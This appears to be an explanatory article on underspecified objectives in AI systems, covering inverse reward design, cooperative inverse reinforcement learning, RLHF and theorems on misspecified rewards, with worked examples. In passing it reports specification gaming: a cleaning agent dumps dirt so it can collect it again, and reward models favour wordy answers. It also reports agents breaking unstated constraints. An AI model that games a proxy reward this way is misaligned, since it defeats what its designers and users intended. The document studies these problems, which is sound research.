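# Underspecified objectives in AI systems and how people complete them through interaction

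## Why objectives given to machines are left incomplete

An objective is underspecified if it does not settle what an AI system should do in some of the cases it will meet. "Objective" here means whatever people want the system to bring about, whether they express it as a numerical reward, an instruction or a set of written principles. Almost all instructions that people give each other are underspecified, and people mostly cope. Since the mid-2010s, some AI research has tried to give machines a similar ability. Designers deliberately leave part of the objective blank, and the system infers the rest from what people write, say, do and correct.

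Suppose someone types a request to a shopping assistant to order the ingredients for Saturday's chocolate cake, use good chocolate, and keep it cheap. A friend could work with that, but software that has to place the order needs details the request leaves out. It doesn't specify whether to order flour and sugar that are already in the cupboard, or what to do if the shop has run out of butter. Good chocolate costs more than ordinary chocolate, and the request doesn't specify how to balance quality against price. The cake may also need a filling, which the person hasn't thought about.

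### Four kinds of incompleteness

The cupboard question is ambiguous. The words can be read in more than one way, the person has one reading in mind, and a short answer would settle which.

The request contains nothing about the butter. Omissions like this are harder to deal with because nothing in the text shows where they are. Some are predictable. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for grading what agents can do for their users, uses "book a flight" as an example of an instruction that is not yet a usable goal, since it lacks the route, time, airline and ticket class. Anyone who has filled in a booking form knows these details are needed. But no form would remind someone requesting a cake to mention that a guest cannot eat nuts.

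*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often language models fail when part of an instruction is missing than when it is ambiguous. The study adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. Each task had one complete version and six others in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each running in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and manages its tools), attempted every version three times. They succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions. Success fell to 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing, and to 27.8% when the context was ambiguous and 19.4% when it was missing.

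When the instructions omitted the constraints on what an agent was allowed to touch, agents finished the job in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with full instructions, but every one of those finished runs broke the constraints. Agents almost never guessed an unstated constraint correctly. The violations don't measure disobedience, because the scoring applied rules that nobody had told the agents. The figures for goals also need a caveat, because agents' questions got no reply and a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished.

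A request for good chocolate at a low price states two clear goals that conflict. The automated taxi in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, should be safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable, but no taxi can maximize all five at once. Written principles for language models can also conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, sorts its principles into ranked authority levels (root, system, developer, user, guideline). *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) explains that when principles conflict, the one at the higher level takes priority. That ranking alone cannot settle a conflict between two principles on the same level.

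In practice, the kinds of incompleteness overlap. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes scenarios in which OpenAI's models disagreed with each other and often broke the spec, because every available answer violated some principle. The paper distinguishes these contradictions from ambiguous wording, but traces them to an omission in the spec's section on restricted content, which had not listed the risks in question. *Mind the Gap* (2026) observes that a specification that contradicts itself or fails to cover a case leaves the resolution to annotators and training algorithms, so somebody's discretion fills the gap whether or not anyone planned it.

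The person has no view yet on the filling. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiscoverLLM* that a clarifying question does not help in this case, because the person has no answer to give.

### Why a written objective should not be final

The case against relying on more detailed instructions to fix an incomplete objective is nearly as old as AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which can bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also cites "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it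 as consolation money after factory machinery kills his son.

Wiener's warning applies to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which gave research on assistance its formal model, quotes the warning but omits this condition. The condition matters because an incomplete statement of purpose does less damage when people can still step in and supply what it lacks through corrections.

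Russell and Norvig (1995) describe a related problem in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*. If designers score a cleaning agent by how much dirt it cleans up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later version of the example, in *Intelligent Agents*, the agent dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and collects it again. If the room holds one kilogram of dirt, collecting it once scores one, and collecting it ten times scores ten. The agent is working as specified, but its designers wanted a clean floor. They scored the weight of dirt collected because it is easier to measure.

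The designers can fix this by awarding a point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a deduction for electricity and noise. That removes the incentive to dump dirt. But *Intelligent Agents* notes that a machine that does a mediocre job all day can reach the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks. The new measure does not rank the two, and the designers probably had no opinion either until they saw the machines side by side.

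Patching an objective until it is nearly complete does not guarantee nearly the right behaviour, and the result can be very bad. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) considers a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose fixed objective mentions only some of them. If the attributes compete for shared resources, and each yields less extra value the more of it there is, then optimising the partial objective eventually drives the omitted attributes as low as they can go, and the person's loss can grow without limit. For example, an assistant that buys cake ingredients but scores the order on chocolate alone will move money from eggs and flour to chocolate until no cake can be made, and a stronger optimiser will reach that point sooner. The result depends on the objective staying fixed. Hadfield-Menell also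 shows that the person can, in theory, end up better off by revising the objective as the world changes.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) argues that objectives remain incomplete because there are too many possible situations to write a rule for each, and because a phrase such as "no harmful bias" changes its meaning with the context. The paper takes this argument from the economics of incomplete contracts.

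### Unknown content and missing objectives

An instruction to "maximise what this person wants" is a complete objective, though it may not look like one. Similarly, an instruction to buy whatever is on Anna's list fixes exactly what counts as success, even for someone who has not seen the list. That person does not yet know what to buy, but there are ways to find out.

Research on assistance uses "deliberately incomplete" in this sense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues motivate the idea with a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee. If the robot simply adopts the wants it observes, it will want coffee too. They instead give the robot one permanent objective, reward for the human, and leave it to learn what that reward is. In the assistance game, the model they built on this idea, the person and the assistant share a single reward function, whose parameters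 are written θ (theta). The person knows θ, but the assistant initially knows only which values are possible and how likely each one is.

Ambiguity fits this scheme easily, with θ standing for whichever reading the person has in mind. Conflict also fits, with θ as the trade-off between goals, such as how many euros the person would pay for better chocolate. Silence fits only if the designers allowed for the missing consideration. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a coffee robot that learns to correct its sleepy owner's mistakes. The owner usually orders rich drinks but sometimes picks a lighter one to stay within her weekly calorie budget. The robot's model has no place for a calorie budget, so it treats the light orders as errors and ends up making only rich drinks, against her plan to control her weight.

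The undecided filling does not fit at all, because θ has no value yet for the assistant to discover. The objective is missing, at least for now, and more evidence about what the person currently wants would not supply it.

### The basic definitions, on one purchase

Suppose that the only open matter in the cake order is the fat. The assistant can buy butter or margarine, and the person cares mostly about taste or mostly about price. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or action, higher meaning better. This one depends on θ:

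| | Butter | Margarine |
|---|---|---|
| θ = taste | 3 | 1 |
| θ = price | 1 | 2 |

The assistant's belief is its probability distribution over the values of θ, and its belief before any evidence is called the prior. If the prior is one half for each value, butter has an expected reward of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 and margarine has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so the assistant should buy butter.

Now the assistant learns that last week the person chose between the same two products and took margarine. Bayes' rule says how far to move: multiply the old probability of each value of θ by the probability of the observed choice under that value, then rescale so that the results add up to one. To apply it, the assistant needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given θ behaves. If people always picked what suited them best, one tub of margarine would prove that price comes first. But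 people grab the wrong tub. The usual allowance for this is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, choice rule:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action. For a single purchase, Q is the number in the table. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person becomes almost certain to pick the best option.

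With β = 1, a taste shopper buys margarine with probability 0.12 and a price shopper with probability 0.73. By Bayes' rule, seeing a margarine purchase raises the probability of "price" from 0.50 to 0.86. The expected value is now about 1.28 for butter and 1.86 for margarine, so the assistant switches to margarine.

The result depends heavily on β. If β is 0.2, which describes a very careless shopper, the same purchase raises the probability of "price" only to 0.58, and butter stays ahead. If β is 5, the assistant is more than 99.99% sure after one trip to the shop. Only the assumption about the shopper differs between these cases, since the evidence and the reward table are the same. Leaving a blank in the objective therefore avoids the vacuum designers' mistake, but it makes the assistant depend on its model of the human.

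The calculation is a small example of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, assuming the agent is pursuing that reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and finds a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. IRL rarely has a unique answer because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the Bayesian version used here assigns a probability to each candidate.

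Most real tasks take more than one step. The standard model for them is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to the next, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. In this model, the system can see the current state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), it receives only observations whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. Assistance researchers put θ into the hidden part of the state and treat what the person does as observations.

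It is a classic result that an optimal policy for a POMDP can depend on the belief alone, rather than on the whole history of what has happened. For the table above, one such policy is to buy margarine if the probability of "price" is above two thirds, and butter otherwise. Longer problems are much harder to solve because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, as Hadfield-Menell explains.

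Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a prominent way of training chat assistants, uses the same choice rule. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained language model on high-quality examples. They then show human raters two responses to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and fit a reward model, a function that gives any response a score r. Stanczak and colleagues give the usual assumption about the raters, with x for the prompt and y₁ and y₂ for the responses:

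P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. If the model scores the preferred response 2 and the other 1, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, the same figure as for the price shopper. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average negative logarithm of that probability. In the last stage, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its responses score higher.

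Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. The comparisons cover only the prompts and responses that raters saw, and scores for anything else are extrapolated. In an example from Stanczak and colleagues, an assistant trained for helpfulness might learn to write long, wordy answers because length earns a higher score even where it does not help the user. Standard RLHF also fits a single reward function rather than a distribution over candidates, so the final stage has no record of where the raters' evidence was thin. It optimizes a score that reflects length as strongly as one that reflects accuracy.

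## Reading a written objective as evidence of what was meant

An assistant that scores a cake order on chocolate alone treats an incomplete reward function as complete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies exactly when this must lead to a bad outcome. In its model, the person values L attributes that compete for resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The written reward includes only J of these attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

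Suppose the cake order has a budget of €20. The person's utility is the natural logarithm of the euros spent on chocolate plus the natural logarithm of the euros spent on everything else, but the written reward counts only the chocolate.

| Chocolate | Everything else | Written reward | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €10 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| €15 | €5 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| €19 | €1 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
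| €19.99 | €0.01 | 3.00 | −1.61 |

The written reward can never rise above about 3, but the person's utility has no lower limit.

The machine drains the omitted attributes because lowering them frees resources, and spending those resources on a mentioned attribute raises the written reward. It can keep raising the reward this way while any omitted attribute is above its floor, so it settles on a final state only when all of them have reached their floors.

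Reaching the floor is not always a disaster. For example, if the order had to include at least €5 of other ingredients, the table would stop at its second row. The paper's main theorem gives two conditions for unlimited loss. First, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. When both hold, fully optimising the incomplete reward brings the person's utility down to u or below, however low u is. This is true whichever attributes the designer picked and whichever algorithm the machine runs.

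The second condition is also necessary. Without it, there is some incomplete reward that a machine can optimise completely while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. This could happen if moving a euro from flour to chocolate always gave the person exactly as much utility as it took away. Diminishing returns are the usual reason this doesn't happen.

The theorem doesn't establish when a bad reward will lower utility, and such a reward can look good for a while. The paper illustrates this with a content recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only two of these in the reward. Whichever two they choose, total utility rises at first, then drops below its starting level.

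### Revising the reward along the way

One remedy is for the machine to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the written reward is suitable, any increase in it then benefits the person. But nobody has given the machine a list of the omitted attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person replace the written reward, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because a machine could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. With the worst such machine, the person's best choice is to switch it off immediately. The positive results therefore assume an efficient machine, one that reduces an omitted attribute only to use the resources this frees.

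With an efficient machine, the person should reward the J attributes with the highest current sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resource. When €15 goes to chocolate and €5 to the rest, an extra euro adds about 0.07 utility if spent on chocolate and 0.20 if spent elsewhere, so the person should switch the reward to the other ingredients. Small steps in that direction are certain to increase utility. Repeating the procedure continues to increase it until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, provided the machine moves slowly enough for the person to keep up.

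That guarantees improvement but not the best outcome. Reaching the best outcome also requires the machine to hold the omitted attributes fixed and the person to name the most and least sensitive attributes in each round. The proofs assume that the person can tell which attributes matter most at every step, which is difficult for someone who could not list them all at the start.

### What the designer's reward is evidence of

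The machine in this model learns nothing about the person. It takes each new reward literally, and the person has to notice everything that is missing. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed giving the machine some of that work. The paper treats writing a reward function as human behaviour, like picking up a tub of margarine, which an assistant can use as evidence about θ.

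The circumstances in which a designer wrote an objective determine what it is evidence of. A designer usually has a particular environment in mind, perhaps the one she tests the machine in, and adjusts the reward until the machine behaves well there. The resulting reward shows which behaviour she considers good in that environment, but it may show very little about what she wants elsewhere. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such gaps to those lawyers expect in contracts, and calls reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

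Inverse reward design takes the written reward and the design environment, M. It also requires a set of rewards the designer could have written and an assumption about how the machine would behave under each one. It outputs a belief over the true reward.

In the paper's version, every route the machine can take has a list of feature totals φ, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and the reward is each total multiplied by a weight and added up. Let w be the weights that the designer wrote and θ the weights that would capture what she wants. Let φ(w) be the average feature totals that the machine would produce in M if it optimised w. Then:

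P(w | θ, M) = exp(β · θ·φ(w)) / Z(θ)

This is the Boltzmann rule again, with "write down w" as the action. The better the behaviour that w produces in M, judged by the true weights, the likelier the designer is to write w. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(θ | w, M) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β · θ·φ(w)) / Z(θ)

The normalising term Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β · θ·φ(w′)) over every reward w′ that the designer could have written. Without it, a candidate θ that gives ten extra points to every possible route would make any written reward seem well chosen. Dividing by Z(θ) cancels the ten points.

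The term also makes the calculation hard. To find φ(w′), the machine has to solve a planning problem for each alternative reward w′, and there may be infinitely many such rewards. One approximation uses a random sample of alternative rewards. Another replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over possible routes, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The machine works out how it would behave in M under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

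Hadfield-Menell argues that demonstrations cannot always replace a written reward, even if the reward counts only through the behaviour it produces, because people often cannot demonstrate what they want. Nobody can steer a seven-jointed robot arm by setting its motor controls directly, and a machine that infers goals will ignore any command that doesn't make sense under any plausible goal. A written reward, by contrast, always leads to behaviour that is best for some goal.

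### Terrain the designer never considered

The paper's main example is an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where it can. Her design environment contains dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava.

M contains no lava, so the lava total in φ(w′) is zero for every reward w′ that Alice could have written. Two candidates for θ that differ only in their weight on lava therefore give the same value of θ·φ(w′) for every w′, and the same Z(θ). Alice's reward cannot favour one over the other, so the belief about lava remains the same as in the prior. Even an explicit zero for lava in her reward would carry no information, because any other number would have produced the same behaviour in M.

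This uncertainty helps only if the robot accounts for it when planning. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward, each step subtracts 1, and the prior assigns equal probability to a lava square adding −10, 0 or +10. A two-step shortcut crosses one lava square, and a detour over dirt takes six steps.

| | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
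| Shortcut | −2 | 8 | 18 | 8 | −2 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the average reward over its belief drives into the lava, because averaging gives unfamiliar terrain its prior value, which is harmless here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used risk-averse planning. Their robot draws a set of candidate rewards from its belief and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them, so it takes the detour.

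They tested the combination in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square.

In two easier versions, the robot's sensors labelled the terrain. One added lava only at test time. In the other, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings for lava, one reporting grass and the other the target. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that optimised the written reward directly. It also preferred the target on which both sensors agreed.

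The two harder versions removed the labels and gave the robot 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the experimenters fitted this reward directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 sampled examples, the results followed much the same pattern as before. When the reward instead relied on a classifier that recognised only the three familiar terrains, every method did worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

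These results date from 2017 and come from small grids with simple rewards. No human designers took part, so the experiments don't test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes. The method also fails if no candidate comes close to the true reward. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three would probably not capture what Alice wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said the Bayesian inference then available was not good enough to track this kind of uncertainty in systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

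### When caution stalls the assistant

Without the detour, the cautious robot stays where it is, even though the shortcut is worth 8 on average. It would also stay if the unfamiliar square held a pot of gold. The robot learns nothing new about Alice's wishes by standing still, so its belief and its decision don't change.

The choice to put zeros in the bottom row also matters. As with the scores in RLHF, adding a constant to every entry in one column leaves the belief unchanged. It doesn't change how the options rank by average, but it can change how they rank by worst case. If the shortcut is set to zero in every column instead, the detour becomes 6, −4 and −14, and staying put becomes 2, −8 and −18. The shortcut now has the best worst case, so the same cautious robot drives into the lava.

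Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed because of these constants, and that it took him a long time to find out why. The fix is to choose a reference point on which all the candidate rewards must agree. That choice determines what the robot falls back on when it is very unsure. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tends to stay there. If it is the average behaviour from training, the robot tries to repeat what it did in training. The second option worked best in Lavaland, where the test map was mostly familiar ground. The designer has to specify the fallback, since the robot cannot infer it from the reward.

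### Asking the designer to compare rewards

The other response to a stalled assistant is to get more evidence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turned reward design into a series of questions. In its example, Alice is setting up a flight-shopping assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight in training, a $7 nonstop, and never notices that she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights. Later the assistant buys an overnight flight because it is cheaper.

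Inverse reward design would not have shown whether Alice would pay more to avoid an overnight flight, because the assistant would learn from her reward only that the $7 flight was the best one available. The active version asks her to choose between two rewards, one that leads to an $8 daytime flight and one that leads to a $6 overnight flight, neither of which she would normally want. She picks the reward that leads to the $8 flight, so the assistant can infer that avoiding the overnight flight matters more to her than saving $2.

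The assistant chooses the question with the largest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward. A question with two equally likely answers yields one bit if her reward fully determines the answer, and nothing if she would answer at random. Information gain differs from the value of information, which measures how much an answer would improve the assistant's decisions. Some questions offer a short list of complete rewards, while others fix most of the weights and let her set one or a few.

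The tests used two settings, a shop with 100 flights and a 10-by-10 navigation grid. They scored the assistant by regret, the reward it lost in new environments because it did not know the true reward function. After as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, the assistant did better than when the designer repeatedly picked from all 10,000 reward functions at once. Well-chosen questions did better still. But the designer was simulated, and her answers followed the choice rule the assistant assumed, with the same β. A real designer's answers would not match the assistant's model so exactly.

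The questions also don't solve the lava problem. Alice judges each reward by the behaviour it produces in the training environment, and none of that behaviour involves lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this. Their assistant also plans with the average of its belief, which in the lava table means taking the shortcut. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later combined questions with cautious planning. Mindermann and colleagues suggested varying the training environments as well as the questions. A designer who thinks of lava can add it to the map, but if nobody has thought of it, the robot's first chance to ask comes when it reaches the edge of the lava.

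## The assistance game

A robot that uses inverse reward design finishes learning about its objective before it reaches the lava, and by then the designer is no longer involved. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant act in the same environment over the same period, so the assistant can keep learning about θ while it works. The person can take that learning into account when she decides what to do.

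The 2016 version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), has eight components:

| Component | Meaning | In the cake order |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the world | What is in the basket, cupboard and shop |
| Aᴴ | The person's actions | Adding an item, sending a message |
| Aᴿ | The assistant's actions | Adding an item, asking a question, paying |
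| T | Probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Whether the butter sells out first |
| Θ | Possible values of θ | Taste first, price first |
| R | Reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | 3 for butter if taste comes first |
| P₀ | Probabilities of the starting state and θ | One half for each value of θ |
| γ | Discount factor, from 0 to 1 | How much a later reward counts |

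The game begins with a random draw from P₀, which sets the starting state and θ. Only the person sees θ, but both players know P₀, so they agree on the prior. In each round, both players see the current state and each choose an action. They then see each other's action and earn the same reward. T determines the next state, while θ stays fixed throughout the game.

The reward counts towards the assistant's total, but the assistant's policy can depend only on past states and actions. If the assistant could observe the reward, it would know immediately from a score of 2 for buying margarine that price matters most.

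The assistant in CIRL has no interests of its own, and it falls short only because it lacks information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to motivate an employee who has other desires. The game assumes that the assistant has no interests of its own but provides no way to build such a machine.

### From a hidden goal to a second player

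Researchers were already modelling the person's goal as a hidden part of the world. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) used a hidden-goal Markov decision process. At the start of each episode, the person has one goal from a finite list, such as the dishes she might cook or the computer folders she might open. The assistant sees the world and her actions but not her goal. The two take turns, and the assistant can always choose to do nothing.

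Fern and colleagues tested their assistants with people in two game-like environments, where the assistants substantially reduced the work people had to do. They also built another assistant that offered shortcuts to the folder a user was looking for, and it compared favourably with other researchers' hand-coded solution.

In theory, finding the assistant's best policy can be very hard. Even if every action has a predictable effect on the world, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The proof relies on a person whose actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late for the assistant to help.

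The assistant's task is much easier when the person is more cooperative. Suppose the assistant offers help with one action at each step, and the person is competent, accepts any help she can use and loses nothing by ignoring the rest. Fern and colleagues showed that, in this case, an assistant that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. The difference is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. With eight equally likely goals, the assistant misses at most three chances to help on average, because each wrong guess rules out at least half of the remaining probability.

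In this model, the person's policy is an input. The designer either supplies it or has the assistant learn it, starting from the assumption that the person is close to rational. The policy need not be good, and the assistant plans around it as a fixed part of the environment. The model therefore cannot be used to work out how the person should behave when an assistant is watching her.

In CIRL, a solution is a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant. The person's policy can take account of what the assistant will learn from her. Because the two share a reward, she benefits when the assistant understands her better. She therefore has a reason to teach it even without a separate bonus for teaching, and may accept a slightly worse result now to get better help later.

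Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible does a poor job of teaching a robot to make it. She would do better to show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot has been left on the heating plate. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that under inverse reinforcement learning, people cannot even describe their goals in words, because by speaking they only show the system how they would like it to talk.

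### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-step game about office supplies to show the value of teaching. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The assistant gets no more evidence about θ once its turn comes, and its best policy is then to act as if θ were equal to its average under the assistant's belief. The paper proves this for all games with a learning phase followed by a phase in which the assistant works alone. If the average is m, then 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and 50 of each are worth 50. The assistant should therefore make both products if m is between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise make only the more valuable one.

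Suppose first that the person gives an expert demonstration, making whatever is worth most right away. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. An assistant that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

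Now suppose that θ is 0.49, and the person knows how the assistant will respond:

| Person makes | Reward now | Assistant makes | Reward from that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

The expert demonstration is to make two staples. If the person makes one paperclip and one staple instead, they give up 0.02 in reward now and gain 4.1 from the assistant's response.

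The same calculation works for any θ. Two staples lead to a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), two paperclips lead to 92θ, and one of each always leads to 51. One of each is at least as good as two staples when

51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446,

and at least as good as two paperclips when

51 ≥ 92θ, which means θ ≤ 51/92 ≈ 0.554.

So the person should make one of each whenever θ is in the interval [41/92, 51/92]. The assistant has no reason to change its response. When the person makes two staples, the average θ is now about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still best. When the person makes one of each, the average is still 0.5. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

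Expert demonstrations are a poor way to teach the assistant here because they show only which product the person prefers. The assistant also needs to know whether she values the two products almost equally, because if she does, 50 of each are worth more to her than 90 of one.

In this game, teaching raises the total, averaged over all values of θ, only from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes the person's choice for just 11% of those values. The paper's theorem is only that in some games, the best response to an assistant that expects expert demonstrations is to give some other kind of demonstration.

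Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation. A robot watched a demonstrator move around a grid, then started from a random square and acted on what it had learned. Expert demonstrators went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. Instructive demonstrators gave up some reward to teach the robot more accurately, for example by visiting two high-reward areas instead of one. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward after instructive demonstrations, and its estimates were more accurate.

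The robot learned best from instructive demonstrations when it expected the demonstrator to be fairly reliable but not perfect. It learned nothing if it expected random moves. If it expected perfect ones, many reward functions predicted the same path, and the demonstrator had no way to show which was correct. The demonstrators were algorithms that took the robot's learning method into account, so the experiment does not test whether people can teach this way.

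### Planning for both players at once

Finding the best pair of policies is usually much harder than finding the best policy for one player. When cooperating players have different private information, each has to allow for everything the other might have seen. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time.

In CIRL, the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. This decision-maker is a coordinator who sees everything the players see except θ. In each round, she gives the assistant an action and the person a rule, such as "make one of each if θ is between 0.446 and 0.554". The person checks θ and follows the rule. Each hidden state in the POMDP combines a world state with a value of θ, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of values of θ.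 For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward.

When the person acts, the coordinator knows which rule the person was following and can update its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. The assistant has seen the same things and knows the plan, so it reaches the same belief. As in any POMDP, the coordinator can base an optimal policy on the belief alone. The game therefore has an optimal pair of policies that depend on the history only through the current state and the assistant's belief, so the belief is a sufficient statistic. If two different shopping histories leave the assistant with the same basket and the same belief about taste and price, it can behave identically after both.

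The POMDP can still be very hard to solve, partly because the coordinator has many rules to choose from. If the person has three actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules for a single round.

### Coordinating without a coordinator

The optimal pair of policies is the best that the person and the assistant could do if they agreed on everything before the person learned θ. No real coordinator exists to arrange that agreement, and engineers can program only the assistant's half of it.

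The office-supplies game has another equilibrium in which the signals are reversed, so that two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". When θ is 0.1, the person strongly prefers staples. The players earn 82.8 in total if both use the natural code and 81.2 if both use the reversed one. But if the person uses the natural code and the assistant uses the reversed one, she makes two staples, it makes 90 paperclips, and the total is only 10.8.

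Hadfield-Menell found a similar problem in his thesis, in a game where the person can use her actions purely as a code. Such codes can let the assistant learn as well as possible, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the two players' codes don't match.

The 2016 paper left coordination to future work. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studied a version in which the players repeat a short game many times and each follows a separate learning algorithm. The person sees θ, which can differ from round to round, and acts. The assistant responds to her action and, in this version, also sees the reward. The person's algorithm works out a good joint plan from the preferences so far, plays her half of it and rarely changes plans. The assistant's algorithm adapts to her current plan by trial and error.

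Over many rounds, the average reward is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. It gets there faster if the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing new plans. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

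This is progress on coordination, but the person still has to follow her algorithm, and the paper doesn't test whether people do so even approximately. It also leaves open the case that CIRL describes, a long interaction in which θ stays the same.

### Learning first or learning while helping

A simpler design uses one module to estimate the person's reward function by interacting with her, and another to choose actions that score well on that estimate. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) calls this design reward learning and compares it with assistance, where a single system does both.

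The first module can pass on a full probability distribution, so a reward learner may represent how uncertain it is. But it cannot plan to reduce that uncertainty later, because it can no longer ask questions once it is choosing actions.

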